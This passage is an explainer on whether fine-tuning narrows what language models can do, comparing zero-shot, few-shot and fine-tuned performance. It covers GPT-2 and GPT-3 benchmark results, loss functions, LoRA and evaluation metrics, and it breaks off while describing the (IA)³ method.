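# Zero-Shot, Few-Shot and Fine-Tuned Language Models: Does Fine-Tuning Limit What a Model Can Do?

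## What is the difference between prompting a language model and fine-tuning it?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which calculate these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The two main ways to get such a model to do a particular task are prompting, which means describing the task in the model's input text, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task and so changing its weights. Fine-tuning usually gives better results on that task. But since 2019, when OpenAI tested its model GPT-2 on a range of tasks with prompts alone, researchers have disagreed about whether a model fine-tuned on one task can still do everything it could do before.

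### Pretraining

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are close to whole words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of the input "So long and thanks for". For the next token, the model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to the rest of its vocabulary. To write text, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again.

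The weights behind those probabilities come from pretraining. A developer starts with a network whose weights are random, feeds it billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and compares its prediction at every position with the token that comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the right answer. The result is called a base model, meaning a model that has been pretrained but not trained further on tasks, instructions or preferences.

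A base model can already do some tasks by continuing text. The web has many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a probable continuation of a question. But a probable continuation is not always what the user wants. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example in which an early GPT model, given the input "Translate to French: The small dog", produced "The small dog crossed the road."

### One film review, three ways

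One example task is labelling short film reviews as Positive or Negative. The review "Slow to start, then impossible to leave." should be labelled Positive.

Zero-shot prompting uses an instruction or cue and no solved examples. The model receives this:

```
Is this film review Positive or Negative?
Review: Slow to start, then impossible to leave.
Sentiment:
```

The network processes the text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then compares the probabilities of only two tokens, "Positive" and "Negative". Jurafsky and Martin use the same method to get a sentiment label from a model that only predicts tokens. If "Positive" has 0.12 and "Negative" 0.08 (invented numbers), the label is "Positive". The other 0.80, spread over words like "Mixed" or "The", is ignored, so a model can pass this test even if it would have written something else when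 generating text freely. None of the model's weights change. Its pretraining text probably contained a great many film reviews with a verdict attached, so "zero" does not mean that the model had no earlier exposure to the task.

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in front of the test item. Here there are three, the first two of which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, chose for the same purpose:

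```
Review: Subpar acting.  Sentiment: Negative
Review: Beautiful film.  Sentiment: Positive
Review: I checked my watch twice.  Sentiment: Negative
Review: Slow to start, then impossible to leave.  Sentiment:
```

The model performs the same computation as before, but on a longer input. The solved reviews change the network's intermediate values, which change the probabilities at the end of the last line. "Positive" and "Negative" might now have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25, because the pattern of the prompt makes a label very likely to come next. The weights do not change, so the examples affect only the output for this prompt, and the next user has to supply them again.

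*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, named this effect in-context learning. GPT-3's input could hold 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples; current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. The word "learning" may overstate what happens. Brown and colleagues meant their terms to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin lean towards the view that the examples mainly show what the task is and what form the answer should take.

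Fine-tuning moves the examples out of the prompt and into training. It has typically used many more of them: Brown and colleagues put the usual number at thousands to hundreds of thousands per task. For each labelled review, the training program runs the model on the text up to "Sentiment:" and looks up the probability of the correct label. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

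L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here θ is the model's weights, N is the number of labelled reviews, xᵢ is the i-th review with its cue, and yᵢ is its correct label. If the correct output is several tokens long, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In their chapter on classification, Jurafsky and Martin calculate that the loss for a film review is 0.36 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.70, and 1.2 if it gives it 0.30. The average loss over two such reviews would be 0.78. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so it is largest when the model is confidently wrong.

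The program then takes a gradient step:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The step moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets how far. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step in a toy classifier with three adjustable numbers: a weight on the count of positive words, a weight on the count of negative words, and a constant. All three start at zero, so the classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5. The training example is a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step changes the three numbers to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the probability of Positive for that review rises to about 0.67.

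The step worked, but it also made negative words count in favour of a film, because the only review in the data was favourable and happened to contain two negative words. Only further examples of bad reviews full of negative words would pull the weight on negative words below zero. Fine-tuning a language model applies the same kind of step to many weights at once, sometimes billions, and has the same risk. The step adjusts the weights to fit whatever correlates with the labels in the training data, whether or not it has anything to do with the task.

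After enough steps, the model no longer needs an instruction or solved examples. Given only the review and the cue "Sentiment:", it puts nearly all its probability on one of the two labels.

### Which weights change, and what comes out

Ruder (2021), in *Recent Advances in Language Model Fine-tuning*, writes the outcome of fine-tuning as a sum:

θ_fine-tuned = θ_pretrained + θ_task

Prompting leaves θ_task at zero. Full fine-tuning allows every entry of it to differ from zero, so each new task produces another model as large as the original. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. In Jurafsky and Martin's sketch, the pretrained weights stay frozen and training adjusts only two small new matrices, A and B, whose product the network adds to a frozen weight matrix. A company can then store one copy of the base model and a small file for each task, such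 as one for film reviews and another for contracts. Whether a low-rank addition also restricts what the network can compute depends on the mathematics of LoRA.

The developer also chooses whether to keep the model's original output layer when fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model in the example above keeps it, so it still gives a probability for every token, and the label is just a word. In an older method, the developer replaces that layer with a classification head, a small new layer with random starting weights and one output per label. The model then takes in a review and returns two numbers, one for each label. It cannot translate the review or even write the word "Positive", because it can no longer produce words.

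Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, call the alternative pattern-based fine-tuning. A template turns each example into text, a fixed list matches words such as "Yes" and "No" to the labels, and the model keeps its original output layer. Ruder adds that this saves data because no part of the network starts from random values. It also makes it easier to test which abilities a model loses through fine-tuning. If a model that kept its language output stops translating, the cause must be how training changed its weights, whereas a model with a new head could fail simply because the original output layer is missing.

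Fine-tuning can prepare a model for many tasks at once. Instruction tuning uses the same loss on many tasks phrased as instructions, each with a good response, so that the model also follows instructions that were not in the training data. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a fixed correct output. A program or a model of human preferences rates each answer the model produces, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. The chatbots that most people use have been trained with both methods. A "zero-shot" result from such a chatbot is therefore a result from a fine-tuned model, and comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning mean little unless the reader knows whether the prompted model had already been fine-tuned.

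### How researchers score the result

A fair test uses examples that the developer kept out of training. In an in-distribution test, they come from the same source as the training data, such as reviews from the same newspaper that were set aside at random. An out-of-distribution test keeps the task but changes the source or the pattern. It might use teenagers' posts about films, or hostile reviews deliberately filled with words of praise. Mosbach and colleagues use test sets that change the pattern deliberately. These expose a model that relies on a spurious correlation, meaning a regularity that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. The two kinds of test are harder to tell apart for base models, because pretraining used much of the web. Jurafsky and Martin warn that this data may have included public test questions, which would inflate the score.

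Accuracy is the share of test items that the model gets right. It is a good measure for film reviews if the two labels are about equally common, but a poor one if either label is rare. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a pie company looks for posts about its pies, and only 100 posts in a million qualify. A program that labels every post "not about pie" finds none of those 100 posts, yet it is 99.99 per cent accurate.

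F1 accounts for this by combining precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the items the system picked that belong, and recall (R) is the share of the items that belong that the system picked. F1 is then 2PR/(P + R). The pie program has a recall of zero, so its F1 is also zero.

Exact match, the strictest measure for free-text answers, counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues use it for tasks such as copying a director's name out of a sentence. Question-answering tests often also report F1 over words. If the reference is "Sofia Coppola" and the model writes "director Sofia Coppola", exact match gives 0. Two of the model's three words are right and no reference word is missing, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. A model that has the knowledge but not the expected format can therefore score very low on exact match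 and well on F1, and fine-tuning is very effective at teaching format.

### Four things that "limits expressiveness" can mean

In their case against fine-tuning, Brown and colleagues argued that the more expressive a model is and the narrower its training data, the more room it has to exploit spurious correlations. They used "expressiveness" to mean the network's power to fit many different patterns, and they saw it as a cause of problems, not as something fine-tuning reduces. People who ask whether fine-tuning limits expressiveness often mean something else, and their question can mean at least four different things.

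One question is about capacity, the set of input-output functions that a network can compute under some setting of whatever is being varied, which could be all the weights, the LoRA matrices or the prompt. For an arbitrary rule such as "label a review Positive if it has an even number of words", the question is whether any setting would make the network follow the rule, regardless of whether training would ever find that setting.

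Generalisation means performing the trained task well on new inputs, including out-of-distribution ones, which differ from the training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on newspaper reviews in which "masterpiece" always signals praise may wrongly classify "a masterpiece of wasted money" as positive.

Breadth is the range of other tasks that the model can still do when prompted. A clear example of failure is a review classifier that answers "Positive" when asked to translate a paragraph into French. Ruder is referring to breadth when he writes that a model specialised to one kind of text loses "its ability to be a general model of language".

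Variety is how much a model's outputs differ across repeated samples from the same prompt. If asked twenty times for a one-line review of the same film, one model might give twenty different lines while another gives the same line with small changes. Users can reduce variety without training by lowering the temperature, a sampling setting. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, halving the temperature raises the probability of the most likely word from 0.44 to 0.59. Fine-tuning can also reduce variety, by changing the model's weights. The loss reaches zero only when the correct output has a probability of 1, so training data with a single answer per prompt pushes the model towards giving that answer every time.

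These can change in different directions in the same model. Suppose a base model labels 80 of 100 held-out newspaper reviews correctly and can also translate them into French (the figures are again invented). After full fine-tuning, it labels 95 correctly but answers every request for a translation with "Positive". Its generalisation has improved, at least in-distribution, but its breadth has shrunk. Its capacity is unchanged, because the network has the same structure and every weight can still move, including back to its old value. On teenagers' posts, its score might have fallen from 75 to 70, in which case whether generalisation improved depends on the test set. Another developer might fine-tune the same base model to write reviews in the styles of two hundred different critics. That model could well produce more variety from a single prompt than the base model did, and still have lost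 the ability to translate into French.

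## What did GPT-2's zero-shot tests show, and what did they leave open?

OpenAI designed its first GPT model, now usually called GPT-1, for fine-tuning. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, pretrained a 12-layer network on more than 7,000 unpublished books. For each task, they added a small output layer and trained the whole network on labelled examples, usually for three passes through the data. The fine-tuned models beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. Pretraining raised the average score across eight of the tasks from 59.9 to 74.7.

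The same paper has a short analysis of what GPT-1 could do before fine-tuning. To label a film review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word. To work out what a pronoun referred to, they replaced it with each candidate and compared how probable the rest of the sentence became. Performance on these tests rose steadily during pretraining. The researchers hypothesized that a network learns such tasks because they help it predict text. For example, a network that detects whether a reviewer liked the film can better predict how the review ends. The 2018 paper mentioned this idea only in passing, to explain why pretraining helps fine-tuning, but it became the main subject of the GPT-2 paper a year later.

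### From one task to any task

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, described the machine learning systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Image classifiers and reading-comprehension systems did well on held-out examples from their own datasets but behaved erratically on other inputs. The researchers suspected that training on one task with data from one domain was a major cause, but they ran no experiment to test this. Their suspicion also applied to all single-task training, including training from random weights. A fine-tuned language model has already trained on text from many domains, so it may not have the same weakness.

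One remedy is to train a system on many tasks at once. The two most ambitious attempts by then had used 10 and 17 tasks, each a dataset paired with a training objective. Systems at the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise within a task. Radford and colleagues reasoned that they might need about as many tasks to generalise to new ones, and that building that many datasets by hand would be very difficult.

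A system trained on one task estimates p(output | input). A sentiment classifier, for example, always outputs a label for a film review. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the user might want a label, a summary or a translation of the same review. Some earlier researchers had built the task into the network, for instance with a separate component for each task. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann et al., 2018) instead described the task in words. Its benchmark, decaNLP, turns ten tasks into question answering, so every example has a context, a question that describes the task, and an answer. Similarly, a translation example can be written as a sequence of "translate to french", the English text and the French text. An ordinary language model can process that sequence with no change to its structure.

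Radford and colleagues then argued that such a model could learn the tasks from next-token prediction alone. Take a sequence made of a task description t, an input x and an output y. The language model's loss on it splits into two parts:

−log p(t, x, y) = −log p(t, x) − log p(y | t, x)

Pretraining minimises the whole sum, while supervised training minimises only the last term, which covers the output tokens. A model that predicts every token as well as possible also predicts the output tokens as well as possible, so the global minimum of the pretraining objective is also a global minimum of the supervised one. In principle, a perfect language model would therefore need no fine-tuning.

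Radford and colleagues called this a "slightly toy setting", and the argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that the pretraining text presents tasks the way users will later ask for them. On the web, the words "Translate to French" can precede many things besides a French translation. Second, it assumes that training gets close to the minimum. In preliminary experiments, large language models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with supervised training. All four models in the paper still underfitted their training data.

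The argument does not work in reverse, which matters for whether fine-tuning narrows a model. Many settings of the weights can minimise the supervised loss, because that loss depends only on the outputs for the training task. A review classifier that answers "Positive" to a request for a translation can still have the lowest possible loss on reviews. The loss therefore does not penalise the model for losing its other abilities, and whether they survive depends on how training changes the weights.

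The researchers collected pretraining data from the pages behind 45 million links that Reddit users had posted and others had upvoted. After cleaning, the dataset, called WebText, had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. They expected it to include tasks that people had solved in passing, such as a news story that quotes a politician in French and then gives the English. They trained four models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights and named the largest GPT-2, though people now use the name for all four.

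### Scores on the main tasks

GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. But these datasets mostly test next-word prediction, which GPT-2 was pretrained to do. The other tests are better evidence of whether a prompt can replace task-specific training.

| Task | Text given to GPT-2 | GPT-2's score | Simple baseline | Stronger systems at the time |
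|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document (CoQA) | Document, conversation so far, "A:" | 55 F1 | – | Near 89 F1 |
| News summaries | Article, "TL;DR:" | 21.40 ROUGE | 20.98 (three random sentences) | 32.75 |
| News summaries, no cue | Article only | 15.03 ROUGE | 20.98 | 32.75 |
| French to English | Example pairs, new sentence | 11.5 BLEU | – | 33.5 (trained without translated pairs) |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Example questions with answers, new question | 4.1% exact match | 1.0% (most common answer to each type of question) | 30–50% (with document search) |

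GPT-2's best result of these was on CoQA, where it equalled or beat three of four baseline systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. A fine-tuned system based on BERT, a Google model, was still more than 30 points ahead, close to the human score of 89. Some of GPT-2's correct answers also came from shortcuts. Radford and colleagues looked through its output and found that it often answered a "who" question with any name from the document.

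ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words they share. The table gives the average of the three. Adding "TL;DR:", which internet users write before a short summary, raised GPT-2's average by 6.4 points, so a few characters of text changed what the model did. But GPT-2 still scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and slightly lower on ROUGE-2 (8.27 against 8.63). Copying the article's first three sentences gave an average of 31.55. GPT-2's output read like summaries but got details wrong, such as the number of cars in a crash.

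The translation tests used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference translation. GPT-2 scored only 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had tried to remove non-English pages from WebText. When they checked, they found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than earlier work on learning translation without paired sentences had used. GPT-2 did better from French into English, where it could rely on its much stronger English.

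GPT-2's Natural Questions score was very low, but the questions are hard to answer without reference material. The paper reports that Alec Radford got 17 of 100 right under the same conditions, though a footnote gives the actual number as 14. GPT-2's probabilities also gave some indication of which answers were correct. On the 1 per cent of questions where it was most confident, it was right 63.1 per cent of the time. The systems that scored 30 to 50 per cent could search documents. Brown and colleagues later listed a score of 34.5 per cent for T5-11B, a fine-tuned model that had no documents either. T5-11B is about seven times the size of GPT-2, so that comparison does not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of size.

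Radford and colleagues described all these tests as zero-shot because no weights changed. Most researchers now use the definitions in Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper, under which the translation and Natural Questions tests were few-shot, since their prompts contained solved examples. Brown and colleagues noted that the older phrase "zero-shot transfer" was ambiguous for this reason. CoQA is a borderline case because its prompts had no examples from other documents, but the earlier turns of the conversation showed what an answer looks like. The summarisation test was zero-shot in both senses. Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice.

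### An ability that the scoring hid

LAMBADA is a test in which a model reads a passage and predicts its last word. Paperno and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, chose passages on which several simple language models had failed, so that a model would need the wider context to succeed. Every model they tested did worse than picking a random capitalised word from the passage, which was right 7 per cent of the time.

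GPT-2 was right 52.66 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were words that could come next but could not end the sentence. Suppose a passage about a family's search for a missing boy, Tom, ends with "The door opened, and there, muddy but unhurt, stood". The answer is "Tom". But nothing in the input indicates that only one word is left, and the sentence could well go on "the boy" or "her brother". A language model might therefore give "the" a probability of 0.30, "her" 0.20 and "Tom" 0.15 (invented numbers). The scoring software takes the most probable word, "the", and marks the model wrong.

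Radford and colleagues added a filter that banned stop words (very common words such as "the" and "her"). In the example, "Tom" would then be the most probable word left. Accuracy rose to 63.24 per cent, about four points above the previous record, with the same weights and passages. Overlap between WebText and the test explains little of this accuracy, since leaving out every passage with any overlap lowered it only to 62.9 per cent.

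Kuchnik and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, later took the idea further with software that restricts which outputs a model can give. On 500 LAMBADA passages, the largest GPT-2's score rose from 41.6 to 71 per cent as they added restrictions, including a requirement that the text end after the predicted word. With all the restrictions, the smallest GPT-2's score rose from 27 to 52.2 per cent, which is higher than the unrestricted score of the largest GPT-2, a model more than ten times as big.

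Solved examples can serve the same purpose as a filter. Brown and colleagues presented LAMBADA passages as fill-in-the-blank questions, with examples that each had a one-word answer, and GPT-3 gained about ten points over its zero-shot score. The smallest model in the same series lost almost 20 points, so examples help only if the model is good enough at using them.

These results make gains from fine-tuning harder to interpret. If someone had fine-tuned GPT-2 on LAMBADA passages and gained ten points, they might have concluded that training had taught the model to use long contexts. But a list of banned words produced the same gain. A low zero-shot score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the prompt does not make clear what counts as an answer.

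### The missing comparison with a fine-tuned GPT-2

The GPT-2 paper has no results for a fine-tuned GPT-2. The systems that beat it also used different networks and training data, so task-specific training may not account for all of their lead. Radford and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear where the ceiling is with finetuning", and planned to fine-tune GPT-2 on decaNLP and on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. They doubted that GPT-2 would catch up with BERT even then, because a GPT model's representation of a word can use only the words before it, while BERT's can use the words on both sides.

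Within months, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI gave a first answer in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They tested the second-largest GPT-2 on the same news-summary task, with the same "TL;DR:" cue. The prompted model had an average ROUGE of 20.6 and the fine-tuned model 31.1, just below the 31.6 for copying the article's opening sentences. The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each model against the articles. Six of the prompted model's summaries and 19 of the fine-tuned model's contained no unsupported statements. This suggests that fine-tuning improved more than format, though the sample was small. Fine-tuning helped much less with summaries of Reddit posts, raising average ROUGE from 10.6 to 11.9 and the number of accurate summaries from 6 to 8 out of 30.

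In *Think Big, Generate Quick*, Bergner, Skliar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-weight model on the news summaries. It scored 40.5 on ROUGE-1 and 19.1 on ROUGE-2, compared with 29.3 and 8.3 with a prompt in 2019. They also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to translate English into French. It scored 35.7 BLEU, compared with 5 for the largest GPT-2 with a prompt.

The translation gain probably has a different cause from the LAMBADA gain. GPT-2 had seen very little French, and Bergner and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps of 128 examples each, so fine-tuning must have taught the model a good deal of French. But fine-tuning does not always make up for scarce pretraining data. In *Exploring Versatile Generative Language Model Via Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, Lin and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on German translation and found that it still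 trailed the best systems. They attributed this to the lack of German in WebText and a tokeniser built for English.

The most systematic comparison is in *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which tested the same GPT-2 models with several methods on seven of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The tasks included answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

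| Average score on SuperGLUE | GPT-2, 117 million weights | GPT-2, 345 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt, no training | 48.2 | 47.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a new classification head | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a hand-written prompt | 70.2 | 74.9 |
| Fine-tuning with a trained prompt (P-tuning) | 70.4 | 75.6 |

Every form of fine-tuning beat prompting, by 15 to 28 points. Liu and colleagues chose their training settings on the same data they report, which raises the fine-tuned scores a little but could hardly explain a gap that large. The method of fine-tuning also mattered a lot. With a new classification head, the larger model gained almost nothing from its extra size. When training kept the original output layer and put the task in a prompt, the larger model gained nearly 12 points and overtook a BERT model of similar size, which scored 73.1 with the same method.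 So at least part of GPT-2's reputation for weak language understanding came from how people had fine-tuned it.

Liu and colleagues' method, P-tuning, replaces some of the prompt's words with vectors, which are lists of numbers that don't have to match any real word, and adjusts those numbers by gradient descent. On SuperGLUE they trained the model's weights at the same time. In another experiment, on LAMA, they froze the weights and trained only the prompt. LAMA tests factual recall by having the model complete sentences such as "Dante was born in". The 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 got 22.8 per cent right with hand-written prompts, 46.5 per cent with fine-tuning on prompted examples, and 54.4 per cent with a trained prompt and frozen weights.

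Here fine-tuning did worse than leaving the weights alone. Liu and colleagues suggested that it may have overwritten facts from pretraining, but they did not check this, for instance by counting facts the model had recalled before fine-tuning and missed afterwards. BERT's results make the explanation less convincing, because its scores were almost the same with fine-tuning as with a trained prompt, although fine-tuning should be able to overwrite its facts too. The result shows that the hand-written prompts had brought out less than half of what the frozen model could recall with a better input. Some of the gain may have come from learning which answers are common, since the trained prompts had learned from similar facts.

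These studies mostly measured performance on the task the model was trained for, so they provide little evidence about breadth. An early exception is *LAMOL* (2019), which fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on five decaNLP tasks in sequence to study how a model can learn new tasks without losing earlier ones.

### The GPT-3 paper's case against relying on fine-tuning

In 2020, Brown and colleagues described GPT-2's results as "far inferior to fine-tuning", but they still gave three reasons for wanting to do without fine-tuning.

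One practical argument against fine-tuning was that it needs a new labelled dataset for each task, and a large one is hard to collect for a task like critiquing a short story. This argument is weaker now, because fine-tuning doesn't always need a large dataset. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a far smaller model than GPT-3, with 32 training examples per task and 32 more for choosing settings. It beat GPT-3's few-shot scores on six of seven SuperGLUE tasks.

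Another concern was that an expressive model may learn spurious correlations from narrow data. Fine-tuning creates this risk because developers make models large so that they can absorb a lot of varied text, then train them on a narrow dataset. Brown and colleagues cited evidence that larger models do not always generalise better out-of-distribution. They warned that a fine-tuned model with a human-level benchmark score may be worse at the underlying task than the score suggests.

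If fine-tuning reduced the range of patterns a network could fit, it would also reduce this risk. The argument is therefore about generalisation, and only experiments that give prompted and fine-tuned models the same examples can test it properly. Prompted models can also rely on shortcuts, as GPT-2 did when answering "who" questions. Brown and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that zero-shot use avoids spurious correlations unless they are very common in the pretraining data.

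The remaining reason Brown and colleagues gave was that people can usually do a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of examples. People can also mix tasks freely, for example by doing a sum in the middle of a long conversation, and Brown and colleagues wanted language models to be able to do the same. Of their reasons, this one is the closest to a claim about breadth, but they presented it as a goal for prompting and gave no evidence about which abilities a model loses in fine-tuning. They left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work, so their paper, like the GPT-2 paper, compares a prompted model with other groups' fine-tuned models.

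## How large is the gap between prompted and fine-tuned performance?

Most published comparisons give prompting and fine-tuning the amount of data each typically uses, and usually test them on different models. These comparisons show how much performance a user loses by prompting instead of fine-tuning, but they can't isolate the effect of changing the weights. By this rough measure, the gap has shrunk a great deal since GPT-2, but much more on some tasks than others.

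### GPT-3's scores in 2020

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues tested it with no examples, with one example, and with a longer few-shot prompt. They compared its scores with those of the best fine-tuned systems they could find.

| Task | No examples | One | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document (CoQA, F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
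| Quiz questions (TriviaQA, % correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 (with document search) |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions, % correct) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 (with document search) |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Questions that may have no answer (SQuAD 2.0, F1) | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| Teacher–student dialogues (QuAC, F1) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
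| High-school English exams (RACE, % correct) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Counting and arithmetic over a passage (DROP, F1) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

Without any solved examples, GPT-3 beat GPT-2's score of 55 on CoQA by more than 26 points, and examples added another 3.5. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 without examples did better than the fine-tuned T5-11B, which scored 50.1 per cent (60.5 with extra pretraining aimed at question answering). In translation from French, a single example raised GPT-3's score by 12.5 BLEU. One pair of sentences can't have taught it much French, so the example presumably showed it what the output should look like. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with a supervised score of 35.0 for translation from French, but doubted that this was really the best. In translation into French, GPT-3 was still 13 points behind the best supervised score.

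GPT-3 trailed badly on the tasks in the last four rows, by 23 to 53 points. On RACE, examples hardly helped. The leading DROP systems added symbolic calculation to the neural network, so fine-tuning doesn't account for all of the gap on DROP.

On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 had 32 examples per task, or 256 in total. BERT-Large, a model more than 500 times smaller, had trained on 125,000.

| SuperGLUE task | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned system |
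|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tasks | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| Filling in a name in a news story (ReCoRD) | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| Whether a text supports a claim (CB) | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
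| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| Questions with several right answers (MultiRC) | 30.5 | 24.1 | 62.3 |

GPT-3's scores varied widely around the average. It came within three points of the best system on COPA and ReCoRD but scored at chance on WiC, even though Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task. They noticed that the tasks GPT-3 did poorly on often involved comparing two sentences. ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, fits this pattern. The smaller GPT-3 models scored about 33 per cent on it, the same as guessing. On its hardest round, the largest GPT-3 model closed a little under half the gap between guessing and the best system.

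### Do examples teach a task or only identify it?

Soon after the paper came out, nostalgebraist (2020) argued in a blog post, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, that these results were weak. GPT-3 had done only moderately well on SuperGLUE. When he later reviewed the post, he called matching BERT with 175 billion weights "an underwhelming punchline" and, if anything, an argument against prompting.

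He also questioned what the examples were for. Brown and colleagues reported that the SuperGLUE score rose steadily with the number of examples, but nostalgebraist saw in the same graph a jump from no examples to one and then a nearly flat line. The arithmetic tests puzzled him more. Brown and colleagues had put 50 solved sums in the prompt, and he asked what the fiftieth could add to the other 49. GPT-3 might have learned ordinary addition from its pretraining text, in which case the examples could do little except indicate that the task was addition. Or it might be able to work out the rules of any formal system from examples, even one in which "+" has an unusual meaning, but he thought that would be remarkable and saw little reason to expect it of a language model.

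He thought a different experiment in the paper was better evidence of learning from a prompt. The researchers defined an invented word, "farduddle", as jumping up and down very fast, and GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence with it. Pretraining can't have taught the model what that word means. All six attempts succeeded, but he couldn't understand why the researchers hadn't run the experiment on a larger scale.

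Many commenters disagreed with nostalgebraist. One listed tasks on which the smaller models had made almost no progress and the largest had suddenly improved, including BoolQ, RTE, ANLI and arithmetic, so a still larger model might make the same jump on tasks where progress looked flat in 2020. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and attributed the jumps to noise. He believed that even GPT-2 knew a great deal about language and that fine-tuning was a very effective way to get at that knowledge, so he didn't see what few-shot prompting added. Another commenter reported that someone had since closed half the gap on WiC just by rewriting the prompt. If so, part of GPT-3's worst result came from how the researchers had asked the question, as with GPT-2 on LAMBADA.

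In his later review, nostalgebraist stood by most of the post. However, he had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice and that OpenAI was only illustrating what the model was like. OpenAI meant it seriously, and he was "blindsided" when the company let developers send prompts to GPT-3 through a commercial service. He also withdrew his remark that this was about the least interesting paper of its kind, since it was worth knowing what happens at such a scale even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". His point about accuracy was sound in 2020, when fine-tuned systems were ahead on most of these tests. He was wrong about practical use because many users will accept a lower score if they don't have to collect data or train anything.

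### Fine-tuning with dozens of examples, prompting with thousands

By 2024, researchers had tested fine-tuning with the small amounts of data typical of prompting, and prompting with the larger amounts typical of fine-tuning. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that developed P-tuning, fine-tuned T0, an already instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights. They used 20 to 70 examples per task, the same number that Brown and colleagues had put in GPT-3's prompts.

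With so few examples, they wanted to train as few numbers as possible. Their method, (IA)³, freezes all the original weights and trains vectors that rescale some of the network's intermediate values. If x is the list of values that the network has calculated for one token, and l is a trained vector of the same length, the network continues with

l ⊙ x = (l₁x₁, l₂x₂, …, l_d x_d)

Training can set an entry of l above 1 to strengthen a feature that helps with the task, or near 0 to suppress one that doesn't. The method trains up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. The researchers also added two terms to the loss. One lowers the probability of the wrong answers, and the other stops an answer's length from affecting its score. In a test that fully fine-tuned a smaller T0, these terms raised accuracy from 60.7 to 63.3 per cent.

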